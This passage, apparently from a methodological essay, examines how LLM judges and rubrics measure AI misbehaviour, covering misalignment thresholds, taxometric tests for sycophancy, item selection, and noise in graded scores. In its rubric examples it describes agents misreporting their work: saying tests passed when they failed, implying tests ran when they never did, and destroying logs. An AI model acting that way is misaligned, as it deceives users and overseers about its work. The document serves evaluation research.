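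Changing the threshold for misalignment can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training lowered the average rate of emergent misalignment at cutoffs of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, but the reduction grew from 1.6 percentage points at the lowest cutoff to 6.7 at the highest. The researchers infer that the training mainly removed borderline answers with scores between 20 and 40. Some growth was likely anyway, because a higher cutoff counts more answers as misaligned before training. But if the researchers are right, a reader who saw only the rate at 30 might think the training had removed severe misalignment, when much of the change was among mild cases.

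Human readers have mostly confirmed the answers that judges flag, and have found others that the judges missed. For *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), people labeled 320 answers without knowing which experimental condition each came from. The judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.87, catching 85% of the misaligned answers and clearing 99% of the others. An independent rater then read 80 more outputs, including some near the threshold, and confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged but identified 20 further failures. A hand check of 100 answers in *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* also found that GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged an answer but missed some that a stricter reader would have flagged. That sample deliberately included many hard cases and had one annotator, so it can't give an error rate for ordinary answers.

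A cutoff of 30 therefore seems to isolate clearly bad answers but miss some that people would also call bad. This makes it reasonable for showing that emergent misalignment exists, since a handful of unmistakably bad answers far from the training topic would be enough. It is much less suitable for comparing a rate of 6% in one paper with 10% in another. Vansh Gupta and colleagues also found a rate of 5.88% after fine-tuning a model on harmless data about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on harmless data about scatological themes. A low rate after harmful training may therefore have little to do with the harmful content.

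The flagged answers also differ in kind. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They expressed each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become. The usual single misalignment rate tracked the average change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But in 68% of the pairs with identical rates, the two fine-tuned models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero across the models on the standard eight questions, but the discrimination score rose by 0.18. Even if each behavior were a category, "misaligned" would label a mixture of them.

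### What would show that a behavior is a category

Researchers use taxometric methods to test for categories by examining the relations between several measures, called indicators, rather than the shape of one set of scores. Ruscio explains the best-known method, MAXCOV (maximum covariance), with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues in a sample of men and women. The researcher sorts people by height, divides them into ten groups and calculates the covariance of the other two measures within each group. The shortest group is nearly all women and the tallest nearly all men, so the covariance is close to zero in both. The middle groups include both sexes, and women tend to score higher on both measures, so the covariance is positive. A peak in the middle groups is evidence of two categories.

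The size of the peak follows from a short formula. If the two measures are unrelated within each category, then in a group where a share p of cases belongs to one category,

covariance = p × (1 − p) × gap on the first measure × gap on the second

where each gap is the difference between the categories' averages. With gaps of two points on both measures, the covariance is 1 in an evenly mixed group, 0.36 in a group that is 90% one category, and 0 in a pure group.

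An evaluator could apply this to sycophancy by scoring transcripts for unearned praise, failure to mention the main problem, and agreement with false claims. The evaluator would then group the transcripts by praise score and check whether the other two scores covary most in the groups where sycophantic and honest replies would be mixed. If sycophancy is only a matter of degree, the covariance should have no distinct peak.

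A single peak isn't enough evidence of two categories, so taxometric researchers check whether different methods agree. In MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut), they move a cutoff along one measure and record the difference in mean scores on another measure between the cases above and below it. If there are two categories, this difference should peak near the cutoff that best separates them, so the peak's location is also relevant to the second condition. In L-Mode, they combine all the measures into one underlying score and check whether its distribution has two peaks.

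These tests are harder to interpret when the behavior is rare. If only a few transcripts belong to the worse category, the MAXCOV peak moves to the far end of the curve, but skewed measures of a property with no categories can produce the same rise. Ruscio recommends simulating two datasets with the same distributions as the real data, one with categories and one without, and checking which produces curves closer to those from the real data. An evaluator could also collect a sample in which the behavior is more common.

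Research in psychology gives reason not to assume that categories exist. Ruscio cites a review of 177 articles in which the original researchers judged 39% of findings to be categorical. After adjusting for the age and quality of the studies, the reviewers estimated the true share at 14%. The tests can also be inconclusive. *Persistently ambiguous* applied three methods to measures of suicidal thinking and got ambiguous results. The researchers required at least three indicators that each separated the extremes of the sample by at least 1.25 standard deviations, and two of the five items on one questionnaire missed that threshold.

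An LLM judge that decides a reply is sycophantic and then gives it high scores on all three indicators would create a peak even if the replies differed only by degree. Using a separate judge for each indicator would reduce this risk, as would using different kinds of measures, such as a program that checks an agent's claims against its log.

If the tests found a category, the evaluator would still have to show that the threshold classifies transcripts correctly, using gold labels for many cases near it. A yes/no decision can be sensible even without a category. Ruscio notes that clinicians can classify people as psychopaths whatever the structure of psychopathy, and a company can likewise refuse to release a model that scores above some level of deception. But the company has chosen that threshold for its own purposes, and applying a different one would require the graded scores.

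## Bandwidth and fidelity: what is lost when rubric items are chosen for agreement

Evaluators can raise agreement by choosing which rubric items to keep, as well as how to score them. A rubric for deception might include "The agent says a test passed when it failed", which two raters can check against a log. It might also include "The report leaves the user with a false picture of the work", which raters will often dispute. Dropping the second item raises agreement, but the rubric no longer covers reports that mislead without stating anything false.

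Psychologists call this choice the bandwidth-fidelity dilemma. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described it in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), borrowing the terms from communication engineering. Testing time is limited, so a test can cover many things roughly (high bandwidth) or a few things exactly (high fidelity). Cronbach and Gleser thought the better choice depended on the decision being made. A broad, rough method such as an interview suits a first look, when the tester can check its results later, but a final decision needs a more exact one.

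Some later writers use "fidelity" to mean how well a measure matches the outcome it is meant to predict. In 1996 Joyce Hogan and Brent Roberts argued that breadth and fidelity in this sense don't conflict, because a measure should be as broad or narrow as that outcome.

### The dispute over hiring tests

Hogan and Roberts were replying to Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, who had asked in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* (1996) whether employers should test applicants for broad traits, such as conscientiousness, or for narrower ones. Ones and Viswesvaran wrote that most practitioners and researchers seemed to prefer narrow traits, expecting them to give a more detailed understanding of the person. They reviewed evidence that broad traits may predict job performance better, and attributed the supposed advantages of narrow traits mainly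 to statistical artifacts.

Defenders of narrow traits replied that a broad score can hide what its parts predict separately. Michael Ashton reported in 1998 that narrow scales for responsibility and risk-taking predicted young employees' workplace delinquency better than any of five broad traits. Sampo Paunonen, Mitchell Rothstein and Douglas Jackson argued more generally for narrow measures a year later.

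The two sides' evidence is compatible if the outcomes differ in breadth. Job performance combines many kinds of behavior, while delinquency is more specific. An employer with several narrow scores can add them up to predict a broad outcome, but can't recover the narrow scores from a single broad one. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to know how deceptive a model is in general needs items on many kinds of deception. One who only wants to know whether it fabricates test results can use a narrow rubric. If the evaluator keeps only the items judges agree on, the rubric may become narrow even though the question is still broad.

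### Why varied items can predict better

Revelle and Garner (2023), in *Dart Boards vs. Fishing Nets*, show with a short calculation how a less consistent set of items can predict an outcome better. Suppose a rubric has k items, each with a standard deviation of 1. The items correlate with each other at r, and each correlates at v with an outcome such as user complaints. The variance of the total is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

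variance of total = k + k(k − 1)r

The total's covariance with the outcome is k × v, so dividing by the standard deviations gives

validity = k × v / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

"Validity" here means only the correlation with the outcome. Alpha follows from the same variance. Imagine a second set of k items just like the first, in which every item correlates at r with every item in the first set. The covariance between the two totals is k² × r, so their correlation is

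alpha = k² × r / (k + k(k − 1)r)

Revelle and Garner use four items that each correlate with the outcome at 0.2:

| Correlation between items | Alpha | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

When the items correlate at 0.3, the total has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.3 = 7.6. Its covariance with the outcome is 0.8, so its validity is 0.8 / √7.6 = 0.29. When the items correlate at 0.1, the variance is 5.2 and the validity is 0.35. Overlapping items add the same information to the total repeatedly, which increases its variance without increasing its covariance with the outcome. Unlike the attenuation paradox, this loss of validity doesn't require items of equal difficulty.

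Revelle and Garner found the same pattern in a survey about household tasks. Five items on tasks such as ironing and dusting had an alpha of 0.85, and their total correlated with the respondent's gender at 0.56. A scale of two items, sewing on buttons and doing repairs (scored in reverse), had an alpha of 0.11 but correlated with gender at 0.67.

The calculation assumes that each item's correlation with the outcome stays the same as the items become more alike. If the items predict complaints only because they all reflect deceptiveness, making them better measures of deceptiveness raises v as well as r. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 would then raise v from 0.20 to about 0.35 and the validity of the total from 0.35 to 0.50. Varied items do better when each one predicts something about the outcome that the others don't.

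Alpha measures agreement between items, but a similar tradeoff applies to agreement between judges. Suppose an evaluator can make only 12 judge calls per transcript. Two judges' answers to the same item correlate at 0.5, answers to different items correlate at 0.1, and each answer correlates with complaints at 0.2. The evaluator can have 12 items scored once each, or four items scored three times each by a different judge each time.

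| | 12 items, one judge each | 4 items, three judges each |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a fresh panel's total | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with complaints | 0.48 | 0.41 |

An evaluator who went by agreement would choose the four-item rubric, although the other predicts complaints better.

An evaluator with data on the outcome could choose items by how well they predict it. Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Revisiting old ideas for scale construction*, did this with personality questionnaires from 4,000 people. They used half the sample to find the ten items that best predicted each outcome, then tested those items on the other half. The ten items for smoking correlated with it at 0.28, compared with 0.18 for five broad trait scores based on 70 items. For self-rated health, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.40. They conclude that consistency trades off against validity, but the ten-item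 scales for smoking and health still had internal consistencies (alphas) of 0.76 and 0.86. The comparison is therefore better evidence for choosing items that predict the outcome than for seeking inconsistent ones.

Safety evaluators seldom have such outcomes, and may have good reason to want a purer measure. A mixed set of items might predict complaints well without showing whether users were complaining about flattery, false claims or refusals, which a developer needs to know to fix the behavior.

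### How CalibratedRubric chooses items

The filter in *CalibratedRubric* selects for agreement between judges, without using an outcome. It starts with a pool of candidate items for each task. Several LLM judges apply every item to outputs from different AI systems, and the filter counts the outputs on which all the judges gave the same answer. Each item then gets a score:

measurability = (outputs with full agreement + 1) / (all outputs + 2)

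The added numbers stop an item from getting a very high score from only one or two outputs. With 15 outputs and the strictest threshold tested, 0.80, the judges must agree fully on at least 13 outputs to keep an item (14/17, or 0.82), since 12 would give only 13/17, or 0.76. The judges' majority vote then decides the answer for each remaining item. Another step picks the items that best distinguish the AI systems, giving no weight to items on which every output gets the same answer.

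On a legal benchmark, agreement with human gold labels rose from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743 with this strictest threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, kappa was 0.661. In two sets of finance tasks, kappa rose from 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.88 to 0.97, but a language model supplied those gold labels, so these increases show closer agreement only with another model.

The increase on the legal benchmark is encouraging because the filter never used the human labels. But it comes from comparing all the items with only those the filter kept. A school could make its marking more consistent in the same way by dropping the essay questions, and the exam might then be a worse test of what students had learned. The measurability score also did little to identify the items on which judges matched humans, correlating with their agreement at only 0.127, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 in the finance tasks. The judges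 still answered yes more often than the humans did, 56% to 63% of the time compared with 47%.

The researchers report that 286 of 624 items survived in one set of finance tasks and 81 of 195 in the other, but not what the discarded items asked about. A stricter filter, which they used for comparison, kept no items for high-risk tasks in one set of responses. That could be because the answers varied too little, as well as because raters disagreed. For example, the answer to "The agent destroyed the log" may be no for every system tested. The item would then be useless for ranking those systems, but still worth keeping in case a later model destroys the log.

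Strict agreement rules also discard items by chance. An earlier finance benchmark kept an item only if three judges agreed on every output and the item separated at least two systems. If each judge makes independent errors 4.5% of the time, all three agree on a given output about 87% of the time and on all of ten outputs only about 25% of the time. With 20 outputs, even good items would meet the agreement requirement only about 6% of the time.

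Whether filtering improves a rubric depends on what the discarded items would have added. Suppose four items about false statements correlate with each other at 0.5, and each correlates with harm to users at 0.30. Their total has an alpha of 0.80 and correlates with harm at 0.38. Now suppose two items about misleading impressions replace two of these. The new items are noisier, so they correlate with harm at only 0.25, but they correlate at 0.3 with each other and 0.1 with the items about false statements. Alpha falls to 0.50, yet the total's correlation with harm rises to 0.43. The replacement raises that correlation as long as each new item correlates with harm at more than 0.18. If judges disagree so much that the new items fall below this threshold, it is better to filter them out.

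Consensus can also improve the choice of items. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two experts compared 136 medical rubric items selected by consensus with 136 from a single generator, across 17 questions. Both rated the consensus items more clinically relevant. But the researchers matched the two sets for how well they covered a reference answer, so the result doesn't show whether consensus narrows coverage.

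### HealthBench's consensus items

HealthBench shows more clearly what a high-consensus subset can leave out. Physicians wrote most of its items for individual conversations, such as a requirement to give a specific dose. Another 34 items describe general behaviors, such as telling the user to seek emergency care, and recur across conversations. OpenAI's HealthBench Consensus subset leaves out the conversation-specific items and includes a recurring item only where at least two physicians had validated it for the conversation.

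The subset has 3,671 of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). It leaves out the other 1,329 conversations and all the items written for a single conversation. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full benchmark averages 11.45 items per conversation.

*RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, used this subset as a training reward because the researchers considered its items unambiguous and agreed on by raters. But raters can agree that an item belongs in a rubric and still disagree on whether a reply satisfies it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 of physicians' yes/no judgments on the 34 items and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so two physicians answering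 at random at that rate would split on about 35%, which puts kappa a little under 0.4. The subset therefore excludes most of the benchmark's items without achieving high agreement between raters.

The choice of items greatly affects scores. In OpenAI's results, seven of its models scored between 32% and 67% on the full benchmark but between 89% and 97% on the consensus subset. The rankings were nearly the same, with only two adjacent pairs swapped. The subset is therefore adequate for ranking these models, but a reader who saw only a score of 96% might not guess that the same model scored 67% on the full benchmark.

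Farrow and colleagues tested which rubric items detect medical errors. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model, inserted one error into each, such as a wrong dose, and graded both versions with the same rubric. They measured how often the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so a rubric insensitive to the errors would get 0.50 and a perfect one 1.00. Items written for each question reached 0.61 and general items 0.54. Both results are poor, and the general items did little better than chance.

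Clinicians judged that the inserted errors would change the diagnosis or treatment in 80% of their reviews. They agreed unanimously on wrong doses, which were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. A rubric can detect a wrong dose only if it includes an item about that dose. In another test, Farrow and colleagues removed the items that checked specific facts from a set of detailed rubrics, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39% for the errors that were hardest to spot. Yes/no scoring does not explain the loss, since the items that caught errors were also yes/no.

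### The precedent of DSM-III

Psychiatrists have long argued over a similar tradeoff in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The second edition described disorders in short paragraphs, and clinicians often disagreed about which disorder a patient had. In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss used kappa to review earlier studies and found poor agreement for many diagnoses. Spitzer then led the work on DSM-III, published in 1980, which listed the symptoms of each disorder and specified how many a patient needed for a diagnosis.

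The effect on content was especially clear for antisocial personality disorder. Older accounts of psychopathy emphasized traits such as callousness and lack of remorse. DSM-III relied mainly on acts that clinicians could check, such as truancy, arrests and failure to hold a job. Robert Hare, a psychologist who studied psychopathy in prisoners, objected that the new diagnosis measured persistent antisocial behavior rather than psychopathy. Most prisoners met its requirements, but far fewer had the personality traits of psychopathy. Nancy Andreasen, a psychiatrist who had worked on DSM-III, wrote in 2007 that the manual had sacrificed validity for reliability.

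Defenders of DSM-III had a good reply. Spitzer and Fleiss pointed out that a diagnosis had to be reliable to be valid, though they accepted that reliability was not enough. Shared definitions also let researchers at different hospitals study similar patients and test which diagnoses predicted the course of an illness. Evidence also supported the behavioral items. The sociologist Lee Robins had followed children from a St. Louis clinic into adulthood and found that early antisocial behavior predicted later antisocial behavior.

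Later experience suggests that psychiatrists could have kept the disputed traits and still reached good agreement. Trained raters use interviews and records to score the 20 items on Hare's own checklist from 0 to 2. The items include callousness and lack of remorse, and the raters usually agree well. Explicit lists of symptoms, meanwhile, haven't guaranteed agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of DSM-5, the 2013 edition, in which agreement on major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28.

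### Adding up many yes/no answers

A rubric made of yes/no items can still be broad. The ten-item deception checklist with varied levels of severity showed that accurate yes/no answers can add up to a fine scale, and Revelle and Garner's formula shows how they can also add up to a broad one. If each item correlates with the outcome at 0.2, then 20 items that correlate with each other at 0.1 have a combined validity of 0.53. If the 20 items correlate with each other at 0.3, their combined validity is only 0.35, about the same as that of four items that correlate with each other at 0.1.

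Splitting a judgment into items may also make judging easier. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, uses pass/fail items because a single overall score requires the judge to weigh many qualities at once and hides how the judge weighed them. However, comparisons of itemized and overall scoring have had mixed results.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a language model as a grader:

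- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to each item in a separate call, and the program adds up the answers.
- **Decomposition:** a language model divides the rubric into weighted parts, and the researchers tune the weights on synthetic examples.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
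- **Prompt optimization:** software called DSPy searches for the instructions that give the smallest error on synthetic examples.

They tested the methods on student essays, answers to biology questions, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and HarmBench, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests. The table shows the average distance from the human score as a percentage of the scale, averaged here over the five judge models.

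| | Essays | HarmBench | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Prompt optimization | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric did best on three of the four tasks, and on HarmBench decomposition had more than twice the single rubric's error. This is a warning for safety evaluators, but it doesn't isolate the effect of yes/no items, because the poor result could come from the weights, which the researchers had tuned on artificial data. The human scores are also unusual. Three people each judged whether the model had complied, and the researchers added up their votes to get a score from 0 to 3, so a middling score may reflect disagreement among the three rather than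 partial compliance.

The list of items is closer to ordinary yes/no scoring, and its results depended on the judge. On the biology answers, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. With only 48 answers, the difference for GPT-4.1 could be chance. The list had an advantage on this task because the experts had also awarded one point per item. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many requirements at once. If they are right, the newest models, which are far more capable than any they tested, may gain little from splitting up the items.

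In other comparisons, too, neither judging an answer as a whole nor splitting it into parts is better in general. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), judges decided whether a reference text supported an answer. Judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than splitting it into claims on one dataset, and 2 to 7 points more accurate on another. On a third, splitting was at least as accurate for every judge, mainly because it caught more unsupported answers. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that splitting a rubric didn't consistently bring judges closer to people. The researchers suggest one reason is that scoring by the share of yes answers ignores how much each item matters to the overall judgment.

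A rubric's content may matter more than its format. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested the same six handwritten checks as a yes/no list, a paragraph to apply as a whole, and a set of 1-to-5 scores with a pass mark of 4. In all three formats, the judges passed 96% to 98% of correct reports and caught every flawed one. With a list of checks written by a language model, they passed at most 4% of the correct reports. When asked only for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had left out a finding, because its instructions didn't include a check for completeness.

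### When a list of items is enough

A list of yes/no items can restore breadth when the evaluator can say in advance what a good reply must contain or avoid. It is especially useful for catching omissions, which a reader forming an overall impression may not notice. The items also have to be specific. A general item such as "The answer is medically accurate" nominally covers many errors, but the judge still has to find them unaided.

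A list works less well when the problem lies in how the parts of a reply combine. An agent could truthfully report that it wrote 40 tests, that the code compiles and that the design follows good practice, and the user might still conclude that the tests had passed when the agent never ran them. A rater using a list to check each statement separately would find nothing wrong. A reply can also flatter through emphasis, as the restaurant reply does by mentioning one real risk after a paragraph of praise. An evaluator can add an item for each such pattern after seeing it, but a rater who scores how misleading the whole reply is may catch the pattern the first time.

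The way an evaluator combines the answers can also hide a serious failure. In HealthBench, each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a reply's score is its total divided by the highest possible total. Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen level is falling. The reply failed to recommend emergency care but earned full marks for relevance, so it scored 0.5. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, instead gives no credit to replies that satisfy fewer than 10 of 30 items. That penalizes poor coverage, but a reply could still miss the most important item and pass. Requiring a yes on every item could fail many good replies. If each of 12 items wrongly fails 5% of good replies, and the errors are independent, only 54% will pass. An evaluator could require a yes only on the few items that matter most and add up the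 points for the rest.

Evaluators can still use agreement to choose items if they first decide what the rubric has to cover. *Item Selection as the Cause and Solution to Validity Problems in Psychology* recommends defining the construct, collecting items that cover all of it, and then selecting among them. For deception, an evaluator could list omissions, misleading impressions, false statements and fabricated evidence, and keep the items with the highest agreement within each group. If judges can't agree on any item about misleading impressions, the evaluator can keep that group covered by rewriting the items or using a graded question.

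## How noisy graded scores from LLM judges are, and when the noise outweighs the detail

A graded question helps only if the extra detail in the answers outweighs the noise. Premise 4 is that it usually does, so yes/no scoring removes more information about the behavior than error. Whether this holds for an LLM judge depends mostly on how reliable its graded scores are, and figures from 2026 imply reliabilities from about 0.2 to above 0.9.

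### Repeated runs, different judges and different wording

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give the same transcript a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in the scores, and variation between runs accounted for the other 44.7%. A single score from GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.58, and a single score from GPT-4.1-mini had a reliability of 0.77.

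Some judges are much steadier, including the Claude models in the tests of Bloom, which almost never changed a score. Setting a judge's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word, doesn't guarantee this consistency. The seven judges in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* ran at temperature zero, and the share of scores they repeated exactly on a second run ranged from 64% to 98%, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

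Scores can vary more between LLM judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In a stability test for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ten runs of the same judge on the same sample had a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 between three judges. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which only 34.4% of the variation in LLM scores came from differences between the texts, and the rest depended on which model did the scoring.

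Some of this variation is a constant offset, where one judge scores everything higher than another. Such an offset can greatly change a failure rate. If scores are normally distributed and one judge flags 5% of transcripts, a judge that is harsher by half a standard deviation would flag about 13% at the same cutoff.

Prompt wording also affects scores, but its effect varies by judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the combination of the two for 5.6%. Gemma 27B gave much lower scores than the other judges with the plainest prompt, but not with the other prompts. An evaluator who reruns one judge with one prompt can't detect such differences. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the reliability found that way applies only to that prompt and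 model.

### Renumbering the scale

The numbers on a scale should be arbitrary labels for the descriptions beside them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested whether judges treat them that way by reversing the numbering, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and leaving the descriptions alone. The study then converted the new scores back, turning a 1 into a 5, and counted how often they matched the originals.

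A judge that scores inconsistently on the original scale will fail this test even if it ignores the numbering. The researchers therefore ran the original scale twice and subtracted the rate of agreement after the reversal from the rate of agreement between those two runs. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time on the original scale but matched them only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a deficit of 0.169. GPT-5.4 matched its scores about as often after the reversal (81.9%), but it repeated them only 86.2% of the time on the original scale, so its deficit was 0.042.

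They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was zero in one of the 35 pairings and positive in the other 34, exceeding 0.02 in 30 of them. On the summaries, most judges had their smallest deficit when checking facts against the source and their largest when judging coherence or relevance, which suggests that the numbers matter more when the property is vaguer.

The deficits show that numbering affects scores, but they don't show how much harm it does on an ordinary scale. Averaging the scores from both directions raised the judges' item-level correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but by 0.04 at most. Part of that gain may come from having two scores instead of one.

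In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more scales on one judge, GPT-5-mini. They had it score the same answers on 13 scales, including ordinary ones such as 0 to 100 and odd ones such as 0.74 to 1.48, and converted all the results to a range of 0 to 100. Compared with the 0-to-5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores moved most on the odd scales. On the ordinary 0-to-10 scale, 9.6% moved by more than 10 points, based on the paper's counts, and some of those scores would probably have changed on a second run with the 0-to-5 scale. Tasks that call for judgment, such as rating writing, were more sensitive to the scale than tasks with a checkable answer (19.9% against 11.8%, averaged over the scales).

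A scale's numbering can also bias a judge's scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate sentences for toxicity on four scales. The models rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points too high on the seven-point scale from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" but was only the midpoint. Among the other three scales, changing the numbering shifted scores by only 0.07 points on average.

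The best-known result on this subject comes from *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, in which twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. This measure falls both when raters rank items differently and when one rater scores higher than another. The results don't support coarser scoring, because raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study varied the range of the numbers but not how finely raters could distinguish items. The 0-to-5 scale also didn't do best on every task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0 to 10 did best.

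### Bunching on a few values

In *The Format is the Filter*, by Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), three LLM judges scored 15,406 chatbot responses from 0 to 100 but used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values. Between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues calculated how many equally used levels would produce as many ties as the judges' scores did. By this measure, the 0-to-100 scale was worth 7 to 10 levels, and a 1-to-5 scale was worth 3 to 4.

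This kind of bunching loses little information, because seven well-spaced levels keep almost all the information in a normally distributed score. In a worse case, from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 Thai bar-exam essays on a scale that allowed half points and gave each one either a 3.5 or a 7.5. An evaluator who collected those scores would effectively have a yes/no score without having chosen the threshold.

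Judges can also compress their scores into part of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average when the human score rose by one point. Errors in the human scores would explain only part of this shortfall. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges often gave more than 8 out of 10 to the better of two responses and only slightly less to the worse one. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B scored the better response strictly higher only 50.1% of the time. Compression doesn't harm a ranking if the judge can give decimal scores, but if it must give whole numbers, small differences become ties.

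### What averaging removes

Evaluators can reduce random error by averaging several scores. *Measured or Real?* (2026) derives the effect from two quantities: τ², the variance of the true scores across transcripts, and σ², the variance of the noise in a single score. A single score has a reliability R of τ² / (τ² + σ²). Averaging K scores with independent errors leaves τ² unchanged and divides σ² by K, so

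reliability of the average = τ² / (τ² + σ²/K) = K × R / (1 + (K − 1) × R)

The Spearman-Brown formula, which has the same form as the KR-20 formula for equally difficult items, gives the reliability of an average of several scores. If a single score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two scores has a reliability of 0.67, the average of five 0.83, and the average of ten 0.91.

The errors are independent only if whatever causes them changes from one score to the next. Suppose that 50% of the variance in a score reflects real differences between transcripts. Another 20% comes from judges' different views of the transcripts, 10% from the wording of the prompt, and 20% from variation between runs. An evaluator who can afford ten scores per transcript has several options:

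| Scores averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One score | 0.50 |
| Ten runs of one judge with one prompt | 0.61 |
| Ten judges, all with the same prompt | 0.78 |
| Ten judges, each with its own prompt | 0.91 |

Rerunning one judge reduces only the last 20%. Its preferences and its reading of the prompt affect all ten scores in the same way.

Averaging scores doesn't reduce a bias that affects all of them. Suppose the stable part of the scores, which includes this bias, correlates with real sycophancy at 0.8, and a single score has a reliability of 0.5. One score then correlates with sycophancy at 0.57 and the average of ten at 0.76, but averaging more scores can't raise the correlation above 0.8.

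Repeated votes from one judge can have nearly identical errors, in which case asking the same judge again adds little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges choose the better of two answers several times each on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to be misleading. The errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Taking a majority of five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The correlations are better evidence than this small gain, because the model does worse than guessing and a majority of independent votes would have been even less accurate.

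Using different models helped more on the toxicity ratings and on a matching set of sentiment ratings. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three judges based on different models, the average deviation from human scores fell by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Averaging three unrelated errors of equal size would cut it by about 42%, so the models' errors on these tasks were mostly unrelated, though that won't always be so. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the Spearman-Brown formula to a panel of five judges but treats the result as an upper bound because judges from different companies aren't interchangeable.

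### How well graded scores match people's

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested graded scores on a safety benchmark that puts models in situations where behaving well has a downside, as when a model must admit an error. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores each transcript from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary behavior). Fifty people scored 50 of the transcripts with the same rubric, five people to each transcript. Their agreement was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, and their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84.

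When Petrova and Burden cut the scores into three bands (fail, borderline and pass), the people and the judge agreed on only 70% of transcripts. That is compatible with a strong correlation between their scores, because two raters whose impressions correlate at 0.8 would agree on 65% of transcripts with three equal levels. The judge had also scored 30 of the 50 transcripts 3 or 4, the scores on either side of the line between borderline and pass. People disagreed most about borderline transcripts, with a standard deviation of 1.01 points, compared with 0.33 for failures.

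The graded score did far better than the yes/no items collected with it. Each scenario had its own list of good and bad behaviors, and human raters and the judge marked which ones appeared. The judge's F1 against the human majority was 0.69 for good behaviors and only 0.11 for bad ones. F1 tends to be low for items that raters seldom mark, and Petrova and Burden suspect that unclear definitions or the annotation interface contributed.

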